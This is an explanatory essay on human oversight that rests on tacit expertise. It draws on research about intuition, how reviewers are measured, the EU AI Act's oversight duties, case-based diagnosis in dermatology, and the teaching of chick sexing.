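# Human oversight that depends on tacit knowledge of past cases

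## What it means to oversee by tacit knowledge

Human oversight means people watching a process and stepping in when it goes wrong. Some people do this well but cannot explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could identify infants developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, asked the nurses how they did this, they at first could not say.

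Such a nurse has tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person cannot fully state. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Recognizing faces is the usual example. Most people can find an acquaintance in a crowd, but few can say which features they recognize. Codification is the attempt to put such knowledge into written rules, criteria or instructions that someone else can apply. Hospital protocols and moderators' lists of banned phrases are both codified knowledge.

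*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI systems as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. Oversight succeeds, on this account, to the extent that it makes harm rarer and less severe. The definition covers the nurse, since it includes professional judgement as a ground for intervening alongside established criteria. The paper treats monitoring as the detection of signals, which requires that cues be available and that the overseer notice them and read them correctly. None of this requires the overseer to put a cue into words. Words matter more afterwards, when a reviewer wants a developer to retrain the system or a manager to suspend it, because a bare "no" gives either of them little basis for acting.

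### Why people cannot tell what they know

Polanyi's line leaves open why people can't always put what they know into words. Harry Collins, a sociologist who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thinks there are three reasons. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* names the kind of knowledge that goes with each.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it stays tacit because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that a colleague needs to hear it. For example, a fraud analyst might have learned years ago that one shipping agent always writes dates in an odd format, and so ignore it. If the analyst never thinks to mention this, a new colleague will flag every one of that agent's invoices. The analyst could prevent this by spending ten minutes writing it down.

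Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the workings of the body and brain, as with balance on a bicycle. An inspector who finds a flaw in cloth by running a hand across it has this kind of knowledge. Collins holds that people could make it explicit in principle. That would not be enough to codify it, because codification requires a written account that the next person can use, and a correct scientific account of balance does not enable a learner to ride a bicycle.

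Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A moderator who has to decide whether a post is banter between friends or harassment draws on how that community currently talks. Collins argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That judgement is a form of oversight, because it decides whether to accept or reject the loaf. Collins believes that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small advances on present knowledge will not be enough. He allows that someone may yet find a scientific explanation of social life.

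Collins also says that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in one skill and feel the same to the person who has them. So when a reviewer says "I just know", their inability to explain the decision is poor evidence about which kind they are using. They may be relying on something that could be written down in a few lines.

### Unwritten, unwritable, unscalable

People who say that an expert's judgement is all in the expert's head may mean that nobody has written it down, that nobody could, or that an organisation cannot get more of it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

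The nurses' case shows that knowledge nobody has put into words may still be expressible. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did not accept the nurses' first answer. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods in which the researcher takes an expert through particular past incidents and asks what the expert noticed, instead of asking for a general rule. The interviews produced cues and patterns, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. In a few cases the sign was the reverse of the one that indicates infection in adults. Crandall and a second colleague, Gamblian, then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme for newcomers. The interviews therefore captured a good part of what had seemed inexpressible. It is unclear whether they captured all of it, because Kahneman and Klein give no figures comparing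 the newly trained nurses with the experienced ones.

Whether a skill can be written down also doesn't determine whether it scales. A small child can learn to tell a dog from a cat without thousands of examples and without being able to state the cues. This skill is about as tacit as any, yet nearly everybody has it. Conversely, an organisation may have a complete written procedure that still takes a specialist an hour per case.

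A statistical model can also copy an expert's decisions without being given the reasons. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whose category was independently known. Goldberg then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that the models remove the inconsistency in people's judgements. The clinicians did not have to explain anything, but the task suited the method because each patient was described by scores on 11 scales that had already been chosen. A nurse looking at an infant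 has no such list of variables, and Kahneman and Klein say that building an algorithm requires confidence in the list.

Even if nobody can copy a skill in this way, it might still spread from person to person. It would spread slowly, first because a reviewer needs to see many cases. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn them. The fire commanders Klein studied drew on more than a decade of experience. Most skills need less, but Collins adds that people can get tacit knowledge only through contact with someone who has it, and an experienced reviewer can take on only a limited number of apprentices.

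Reviewers' time also limits this kind of oversight. Suppose that a reviewer spends two minutes on each item and can concentrate for six hours a day. That makes 180 items a day, so a service that produces a million items a day would need more than 5,500 reviewers to look at everything. If one item in a thousand is a real failure, each reviewer sees about forty failures in a working year of 220 days, which is few for someone who is supposed to learn by recognising them. Reviewers spend the rest of their time on uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, as Gaube and colleagues point out. Software that screens the items first reduces the hours needed, but it may also take away the practice that maintains the skill.

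### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

None of this shows that the unexplained judgement is any good. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree on that question, because Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuitions worked, while Kahneman had studied intuitions that failed in experiments. They ended up agreeing with Herbert Simon's earlier view that intuition is recognition: a cue in the situation gives access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If that is right, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions.

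One condition is a regular environment, in which real cues have stable relationships to the outcomes that matter, even if the expert cannot name the cues. These relationships need not be certain. In poker, for example, good play improves the odds without winning every hand. Long-range political forecasting lacks such regularity, so no amount of experience helps with it.

The other condition is an adequate chance to learn the regularities, which means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who frequently had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions often came true because he was spreading the disease.

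Confidence is no substitute for either condition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt certain. A job title doesn't establish skill either. In a 1992 review by Shanteau, livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters showed real expertise, while experienced court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, and neither the auditor nor an observer can easily tell where the skill stops.

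A reviewing job meets the two conditions if the items carry cues that go with the failure and reviewers find out, soon and clearly, when they were wrong. Feedback is a particular difficulty in oversight. A reviewer who wrongly passes an item may hear about it when the harm occurs. One who wrongly blocks an item usually hears nothing, because nobody sees what the item would have done, and so can block too much for years while believing those decisions were right.

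Kahneman and Klein also describe where a formula is likely to beat an expert. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. In their reading, algorithms win clearly when the cues are so weak that only perfect consistency can exploit them, and when the environment is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. They do not take the review as proof that experts are inept. Human reviewers still have a place between these two kinds of task, but how large a place has to be established from evidence about the particular task.

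### Measuring a reviewer

Since the reviewer cannot justify the decisions, we have to judge the reviewer by the decisions themselves. Recall is the share of real failures that the reviewer catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures. The invented figures below are for two reviewers who look at the same 1,000 items, 50 of which are real failures.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
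|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Real failures among them | 40 | 45 |
| Recall | 40 of 50 = 80% | 45 of 50 = 90% |
| Precision | 40 of 60 = 67% | 45 of 100 = 45% |

B misses half as many failures as A but raises nearly three times as many false alarms (55 versus 20). No single number can show which is better, because that depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

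Both measures require knowing which items were real failures. When nobody knows, researchers often measure agreement instead, meaning how consistently two reviewers judge the same items, or one reviewer judges them on two occasions. Raw agreement overstates reviewers' reliability when failures are rare. If A and B review 1,000 items, flag the same 48 and pass the same 888, they agree on 936, or 93.6%. A third reviewer who flags nothing would agree with A on the 940 items that A passed, or 94%.

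Kappa corrects for this by taking the two reviewers' actual agreement, subtracting the agreement expected by chance given how often each one flags, and dividing the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Chance agreement for A and B is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.852, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.57. For A and the sleeper it is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a similar measure for scores on a scale. Two reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may have learned the same mistakes from the same teacher.

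### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use in hiring. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, organisations that deploy the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026, citing the late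 arrival of technical standards. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

Overseers must be competent, but neither Article 14 nor the competence clause in Article 26 includes a test for competence. An employer can examine an overseer who works from written criteria on those criteria. When the overseer's skill is tacit, the obvious substitutes are years of service and the good opinion of colleagues, but Shanteau lists experienced professionals who performed poorly, so years of service may not show competence.

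*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests a better measure, the rate at which reviewers detect deliberately planted errors. It is one of the paper's proposed indicators for fictional human oversight, where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. The paper is a perspective piece and reports no trials of the idea. Still, planted errors would measure the share of errors a reviewer catches and require no explanation from the reviewer, which is what a test of tacit knowledge needs. However, people can plant only the failures they have thought of, and an employer may value an experienced reviewer most for catching the others. Real failures that earlier reviewers missed would probably make better test items than invented ones.

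## Skin diagnosis: judging a patient by resemblance to an earlier one

Dermatologists often begin a diagnosis by looking at the skin, and they have written rules to help them. The ABCD guideline for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, lists asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter greater than about six millimetres. But Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain*, point out that such features overlap between types of lesion (abnormal patches or growths) and vary within each type. Patients with the same disease can also differ a great deal, although the textbook list of signs is the same for all of them. Papa and Li (2015), in *Evidence of the preferential use of disease prototypes over case exemplars*, consider a disease with ten characteristic signs. A patient can have five of them in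 252 combinations, and five or more in over 600.

Specialists nevertheless do well. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) showed 100 colour slides of 20 common skin conditions to six first-year family medicine residents (doctors in training), six general practitioners and six dermatologists. For half the slides, participants first read a few lines of patient history. On average, the residents misdiagnosed 44% of the slides, the general practitioners 33% and the dermatologists 14.5%.

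The dermatologists answered "don't know" for only 0.3% of the slides, against 7% for the residents, so nearly all their mistakes were definite diagnoses. Their response time was a better warning of error, averaging 7.7 seconds when they were right and 17.5 seconds when they were wrong. A supervisor who cannot get reasons from an expert could at least note which decisions took unusually long.

### What one earlier case does

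Part of the dermatologists' advantage may come from remembering earlier patients. Psychologists call a remembered case an exemplar when a person compares a new case with it. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) tested whether one exemplar could change a diagnosis in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*. In three experiments, residents and general practitioners saw cases of skin disorders and later diagnosed new ones. They did better on new cases that looked like one they had already seen than on cases of the same disease that looked different.

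In the experiments, an earlier case helped doctors more with later cases of the same disease that resembled it than with those that didn't, so the doctors must have remembered something about that particular case. Seeing a patient with psoriasis in the morning may also make psoriasis come to mind more easily for the rest of the day, but that effect alone would help equally with every later case of psoriasis, whatever the patient's skin looked like. The doctors hadn't simply forgotten the name of the disease when they saw a dissimilar case, because they chose from a list that always included the right answer.

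The benefit also appeared when the test came two weeks after the first case. Brooks and colleagues varied the procedure, from asking the doctors for a quick first impression to making them argue for given alternatives before choosing, and resemblance had the same effect throughout. A reviewer who deliberates may therefore still be relying on an old case.

Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports two related dermatology studies in which similarity to an earlier case raised accuracy, by about 40% among residents and by 28 to 44% among medical students. Norman and Brooks (1997), in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, estimate that specific similarity accounted for about 30% of diagnosis in their dermatology studies. The general practitioners in the 1988 research also made fewer errors on slides they had rated at least four weeks earlier. They misdiagnosed 31%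 of the typical slides they had seen before and 46% of new typical ones; for atypical slides, the figures were 48% and 60%. This result is weaker evidence for diagnosis by resemblance, because the doctors saw the same photographs twice and may have remembered them.

Most of this work comes from one group at McMaster University in Canada. Norman, Young and Brooks review it in *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning* (2007) and conclude that doctors at every level match new patients to earlier ones, and that they probably can't observe themselves doing it. That would explain why an expert who diagnoses this way has no rule to report.

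### From remembered cases to a verdict

The exemplar model describes this kind of judgement mathematically. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an early version in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky developed it in the 1980s. The model assumes that a person stores individual cases together with their verdicts. A new case calls up all of them, but the close ones count for far more. The probability of a given verdict is

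P(verdict) = sum of exp(−c·d) over remembered cases with that verdict ÷ sum of exp(−c·d) over all remembered cases.

Here d is the distance between the new case and a remembered one, and it is zero if they look identical. The person's sensitivity, c, is how quickly resemblance fades as distance grows. When c = 3, a remembered case has a weight of 1 if it looks identical, 0.549 at distance 0.2, and 0.050 at distance 1.

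The same arithmetic applies to any reviewer who sorts items into violations and acceptable cases. The invented figures below all use c = 3.

| What the reviewer remembers | Calculation | Probability of "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| One violation at distance 0.2, five acceptable cases at distance 1 | 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.249) | 0.69 |
| One violation at distance 1, five acceptable cases at distance 1 | 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.249) | 0.17 |
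| One violation at distance 0.2, fifty acceptable cases at distance 1 | 0.549 / (0.549 + 2.489) | 0.18 |

The top row might represent an experienced reviewer and the middle row a newcomer. Both remember six cases, one of them a violation, and both may have read the same rules, but the newcomer has never seen a violation that looks like this one. Since no remembered case stands out as similar, the model uses the share of violations among the newcomer's remembered cases, which is one in six. On this account, the newcomer lacks only one case, which a colleague could show them.

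The bottom row is less encouraging for oversight, where real failures are usually rare. The reviewer still remembers the relevant violation, but fifty acceptable cases outweigh it even though each is a poor match. A reviewer who was better at telling items apart would cope better. If c were 6, the same fifty-one memories would give a probability of 0.71. So a newcomer may lack both past cases and the ability to see how different two items are.

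### When resemblance misleads

The formula has no term for whether a resemblance is relevant, so an irrelevant resemblance can affect the judgment. Allen and Brooks showed this in 1991, in an experiment that Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) describe in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers, with a rule that always gave the right answer. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features, which were six legs, an angular body and spots. After practising on eight drawings, participants saw eight new ones, each identical to a practice drawing except that spots had been added or removed. In some pairs this change moved the new animal into the other category. Participants classified those animals more slowly or less accurately than the ones that stayed in the same category as their practice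 drawings, because the resemblance to the old animal interfered with their use of the rule.

Thibaut and Gelaes suspected that the task itself had produced part of this result. Someone who checks the features in the order of the rule can often stop after two, because two matching features are enough to decide the category. The misleading animals always needed a third check, so they were harder even for someone who didn't remember their twins. The easiest animals, those with all three features of their category, were never among the misleading ones. When Thibaut and Gelaes corrected for both problems with 24 students, the effect disappeared. It came back in their next experiment, where the new animals looked more like the old ones. Remembered cases therefore seem to influence judgment, but only when the visual match is close. We would expect this from the exponential in the exemplar model,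 since a remembered case loses most of its weight over a short distance.

In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) found that the examples used to teach diagnostic rules in dermatology substantially biased later diagnoses. Two students can therefore learn the same written rule but apply it differently because their teachers illustrated it with different patients.

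Even a patient's occupation can influence a diagnosis. Norman describes an experiment on reading electrocardiograms, or traces of the heart's electrical activity. Some residents first saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, while others saw it in an 80-year-old woman. All of them later read the trace of another 55-year-old banker, who had a different condition, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart. Across such cases, accuracy was 46% when the personal details matched no earlier patient and 23% when they matched an earlier patient whose diagnosis was wrong for the new case. The traces were deliberately ambiguous, so a patient's job would matter less in an ordinary clinic than these figures suggest.

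Young's (2009) doctoral thesis at McMaster, *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis*, found a similar effect in people who had just learned explicit rules. Young used written cases to teach novices simplified psychiatric diagnoses, with rules that told them to count symptoms and weight each one equally. Each test case supported two diagnoses and described a patient who resembled one from the training in name, age, family, job and place of residence. The novices favoured the earlier patient's diagnosis, even a week later, and became more likely to mention symptoms that supported it. Asking reviewers for their reasons may therefore not reveal this kind of influence, since the novices cited genuine symptoms that an irrelevant likeness had helped to select.

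Novices in Young's experiments sometimes had good reason to rely on familiarity. A rule may list "hallucinations", but a patient describes a particular experience in everyday words, and the novice has to recognise it as a hallucination. Young found that novices gave more weight to symptoms whose descriptions they had met before than to equally valid symptoms described in new words, even when they could reliably identify the symptoms in both forms. Young argues that familiar examples help learners apply a rule, since the rule can't list every way a symptom may appear. If so, codification would require a collection of cases as well as written rules.

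Outside the laboratory, the cases a doctor remembers depend on chance. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) describe research on warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause bleeding. For at least a year after one of their own patients on the drug bled severely, physicians were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to others with the condition. One patient's bad outcome is weak evidence of the next patient's risk. Doctors in specialised clinics have the opposite problem, because they may rarely see some diseases they still need to recognise.

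If experts remember different cases, they should make somewhat different mistakes. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989), in *The development of expertise in dermatology*, attribute errors to unintended confusion with similar earlier examples. Norman and Brooks report that expert dermatologists could predict only 11 to 60% of their colleagues' errors. A senior reviewer trying to predict a colleague's errors may therefore miss many of them. But two reviewers who make different errors can catch some of each other's.

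A doctor can also guard against a misleading memory by checking it. *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) reviews experiments in which psychology students learned to read electrocardiograms. Students told to trust feelings of similarity but also to examine the specific features did better than those given only one of these instructions. Eva also found that making people list the evidence in a case removed the bias from hearing someone else's suggested diagnosis, provided they did it close to the moment of judgement. In dermatology, Norman reports that students who began with resemblance and then searched systematically gained about 10% in accuracy.

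The right balance between similarity and analysis may change with experience. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) found that 12 medical students who had not yet begun clinical work improved when they relied on similarity, especially with atypical cases, whereas residents improved by analysing. Twelve students are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to restrict beginners to feature lists until they have more experience.

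### A store of cases or an average

People might recognise a disease without remembering individual cases. In the rival account, they form a prototype, an averaged picture of the disease that includes how often each sign occurs, and compare each new patient with it. Typical cases would then be easy to recognise because they are close to the average.

An organisation could print a prototype in a handbook, as textbooks already do with the typical case of mumps, but if experts depend on exemplars, it would have to preserve a large library of cases for people or for a machine that consults precedents. Averaging also discards unusual cases. A reviewer who has seen nine ordinary violations and one strange one would be poorly prepared for a second strange one if only the average remained.

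Papa and Li looked for evidence that first-year medical students use prototypes. In their study, 117 students diagnosed 27 written cases of acute chest pain, trained with both exemplars and prototypes, and then diagnosed the same cases again, performing considerably better. Both before and after training, they did best on the most typical cases, less well on the middling ones and worst on the least typical. Papa and Li argue that beginners who relied on exemplars would show little or no such pattern, because they would not have seen any particular combination of symptoms often enough to know that it was common.

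That prediction depends on a strict version of exemplar theory, in which a case counts as typical only if the same set of symptoms has come up many times. Under the formula above, partial matches also count. A typical case fairly closely resembles many stored cases, so even a person with no prototype would find it easier. The gradient before training is stronger evidence, since first-year students would have had few patients to remember and had probably learned about chest pain from lists. But it comes from beginners reading descriptions, and may be weak evidence about a dermatologist looking at skin.

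The 1988 slide experiment fits neither account neatly. If experience worked by refining an average, dermatologists should first stop making mistakes on typical cases, so their remaining errors should be mostly on odd ones. Norman and colleagues calculated the share of errors that fell on typical slides, after adjusting for there being fewer of them. It was 40% for residents, 42% for general practitioners and 40% for dermatologists. The dermatologists made about a third as many errors as the residents, but in the same proportions. The results are also hard to explain with a fixed store of exemplars, because a specialist should have stored many typical cases and have little difficulty with new typical ones. Norman and colleagues suggest that experience changes which memories come to mind. The preceding patients or the place of a lesion on the body may bring the wrong case to mind, and experience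 may reduce such errors for easy and hard slides alike.

The 1991 result is still hard to explain with prototypes alone. A general practitioner has seen many cases of common skin disorders, so one more should hardly change the average, and it certainly should not help most with the cases that resemble it. But the result does not show that experts rely only on exemplars. For a rare disease the doctor may have no earlier case to recall, and Norman reports that kidney specialists fell back on the underlying biology when cases were very difficult. It seems most likely that experts draw on cases, averages and explanations together, and find the cases hardest to put into words.

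### Training newcomers to see

If remembered cases matter this much, newcomers should benefit from seeing many of them quickly, with the answers. Jacoby and Kellman trained psychology students with no medical background to recognise ten types of skin lesion. In each of 500 trials, a student saw two lesions, picked the one that matched a given name, and then learned what both were. The images came from a set of more than 500, so a student saw each one fewer than twice on average and had little chance to memorise it. The students also rated how alike pairs of lesions looked, before and after the training.

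The training changed those ratings. In exemplar-model terms, practice had changed the distances between cases as well as adding cases to memory. If so, a newcomer who received an expert's entire collection of photographs would not yet see the same likenesses in them. The study doesn't show how many people can learn this. Jacoby and Kellman recruited 49 people and dropped 15 who failed attention checks and three whose diagnoses had not improved enough, leaving 31.

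The form of practice also matters. In *Comparison Training Improves Perceptual Learning of Skin Cancer Diagnoses*, learners who compared pairs of images completed more trials than learners who named the lesions they were shown, and were better at classifying single images both immediately afterwards and a week later. Comparison may draw attention to differences that a learner would miss in a single picture. Chick sexing provides the classic test of whether written instructions can do the same.

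In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, Salava and Salmela (2022) tried picture-based exercises with 39 medical students in Finland. The students diagnosed skin diseases more accurately as the course went on, though the course itself presumably accounts for some of the gain.

Ordinary clinical teaching can leave students far from competent. In *Dermatology undergraduate skin cancer training*, medical students correctly identified 11% of 25 images of skin tumours on the first day of a dermatology placement and 33% on the tenth. The researchers retested 30 of them a year later. These students' median score had risen from 2.5 to 9 images during the placement but had since fallen to 6, so they had lost almost half of their gain.

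## Chick sexing: testing whether an unexplained skill can be taught in writing

Chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, and writers on expertise often cite them as people who cannot explain what they do. Egg producers want the chicks sorted early because males lay no eggs, and waiting for their combs to appear would mean feeding them for about a month. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The sexer gently turns out the chick's cloaca, the opening birds use to excrete and reproduce, and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead.

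*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that many sexers say they have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague about a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* goes further, claiming that nobody can confidently put the difference into words and that the more honest sexers just shrug. But the five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they looked at the bead, and some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training.

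The sexers had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. They estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They sorted about a million birds a year and could settle a disagreement on the spot by cutting the chick open. This is close to ideal practice by Kahneman and Klein's standards, since the cue is reliable and the feedback is quick and clear. But the feedback was incomplete. Sexers sometimes hid possible mistakes by putting doubtful chicks with the males, presumably because nobody would look at those birds again.

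### How two psychologists found the rule

Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference between the sexes in a set of 18 pictures published in 1941 by T. H. Canfield, a poultry researcher. He and Shiffrar asked other psychologists who had tried, and all but one admitted that they had failed. Then a newspaper profile led the pair to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years.

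Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson sort several hundred birds and asked him to circle the critical area in each of Canfield's pictures. They then compared the circled beads and found that the male ones bulged outwards, while the female ones were flat or curved inwards. When they sketched the two shapes, Carlson agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

By pointing at pictures, people can convey knowledge that they do not convey when asked for a description. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) gives the example of police forces that have a witness reconstruct a face by choosing among pictures of noses and mouths.

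Biederman and Shiffrar also explain why this cue is easy to teach. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas the apparent length of a line or tightness of a curve changes with the viewpoint, and people judge such measurements slowly and inaccurately. Their second example is a set of seven tanks from NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance. A completely rounded rear turret distinguished the Warsaw Pact tanks, so one sentence is enough to explain how to sort all seven.

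### One minute of instruction

The experiment used the same 18 pictures, nine of each sex. The novices, who had no experience of chick sexing, were students and faculty members at two American universities. They all classified the pictures twice, in different orders, and nobody told them which answers were right. Between the tests, those at Santa Cruz spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet, while those at Buffalo read nothing.

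The instructions on the sheet were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. The sheet described male genitals as round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and female genitals as flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. It included sketches of each shape and a note that males were usually, but not always, larger.

| | First test | Second test |
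|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who read nothing | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | (one test only) |

Guessing would give 50%. The novices probably began above that because many assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, which is partly true. The experimenters did not assign people to the two groups at random, but the groups had similar scores at the start and only the instructed group improved.

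The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after. This shows that the two groups found the same pictures hard, but not that they used the same method. In one picture of a female, the angle of the photograph made an inward curve look like a bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. Anyone who judged by the shape of the bead would probably make that mistake, however they had learned to do so.

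### How far the result reaches

For decades, people had sexed chicks without being able to explain usefully how they did it, and perceptual psychologists had failed to find an explanation in the pictures. Yet the explanation fitted on a page. As with the neonatal nurses, the experts' inability to explain the skill did not mean it couldn't be explained.

These results don't show that a minute's reading made the novices better than the professionals. Canfield had made his pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs in commercial flocks, the expected accuracy was 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. Professionals normally do much better than that, and the researchers suspect that working from pictures lowered their scores. With a live chick, a sexer can press and release the tissue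 and watch the bead change shape.

The researchers tested their rule on the same 18 pictures they had studied to find it, so it may fit those pictures better than it would fit new ones. The words that working sexers used make it unlikely that the rule reflects only chance features of these pictures, but testing it on new ones would have given a fairer estimate of how well it works.

The novices also never handled a chick. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could immediately match professionals on the job, because the work also takes dexterity and a sensitive touch. Even if the novices had maintained their 89.8% accuracy on live birds, they would have lost money at one hatchery in the 1960s, which paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. A sexer there had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything.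 For a thousand birds, a sexer with 99.4% accuracy earned $7.84, while a novice with 89.8% accuracy would have owed the hatchery $26.72.

Unusual birds account for much of that distance. The sexers said they spent their later years of learning on "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers match a bird to a known type when the bead's shape gives no clear answer. The skill would then combine a general rule with remembered examples of the exceptions, much like the mixture dermatologists seem to use. The researchers suggest, but did not test, an album of rare types, which would let a trainee compare in an afternoon birds that might otherwise turn up years apart.

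### What the sexer does and does not know

Horsey uses the experiment in a wider argument about why experts cannot report their cues. Experts may recognise an object as a whole rather than by its separate features, or they may use features without being aware of it. Horsey favours the second explanation, mainly by analogy with reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Yet when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. This suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing.

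On this view, a sexer knows that a chick is male without knowing which cue they relied on. Horsey considers this ordinary, because everyday recognition works the same way. Sexing is harder to learn than everyday recognition because people don't naturally attend to the right place. Farmers had kept poultry for millennia before anyone found a visible difference between male and female day-old chicks, in Japan in the 1920s. Horsey proposes that unconscious learning needs both repeated exposure and attention to the relevant feature. Instruction directs attention to that feature, and practice then makes the judgement fast and automatic.

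If that is right, written instructions and long practice teach different things, and a reviewer needs both. Britain learned this in 1940, when it needed more people who could identify aircraft. The enthusiasts who were already good at it did not know how they had learned the skill or how to teach it, so the new training centres had to rely largely on trial and error. Current courses teach soldiers to look for specific diagnostic cues.

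The analogy with reading is limited because people designed letters to be separate features, and a chick's anatomy may not divide so neatly. In the dermatology experiments, overall similarity to one earlier case also affected diagnosis, even when doctors deliberated. Horsey's account fits ordinary chicks, which sexers classify by the bead's shape, better than it fits rare types, which they match to ones they remember.

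### The cost of writing it down

Economists have suggested that knowledge can also stay tacit because people don't think it is worth writing down. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) separates knowledge that people have already articulated from knowledge that they could articulate but haven't, and sets aside whatever nobody could articulate as "not very interesting". People can choose whether to codify the second kind, and "the choices will depend on the perceived costs and benefits" (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*).

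Most of the cost of codifying knowledge comes at the start. Cowan (2001), in *Expert Systems*, explains that someone has to model the task and settle on a vocabulary before writing instructions. Copies are then cheap, so codification is most worthwhile when many people will use the result for a long time. Cowan and colleagues add that some knowledge only looks tacit. A research group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it, and a visitor will conclude that there is no manual.

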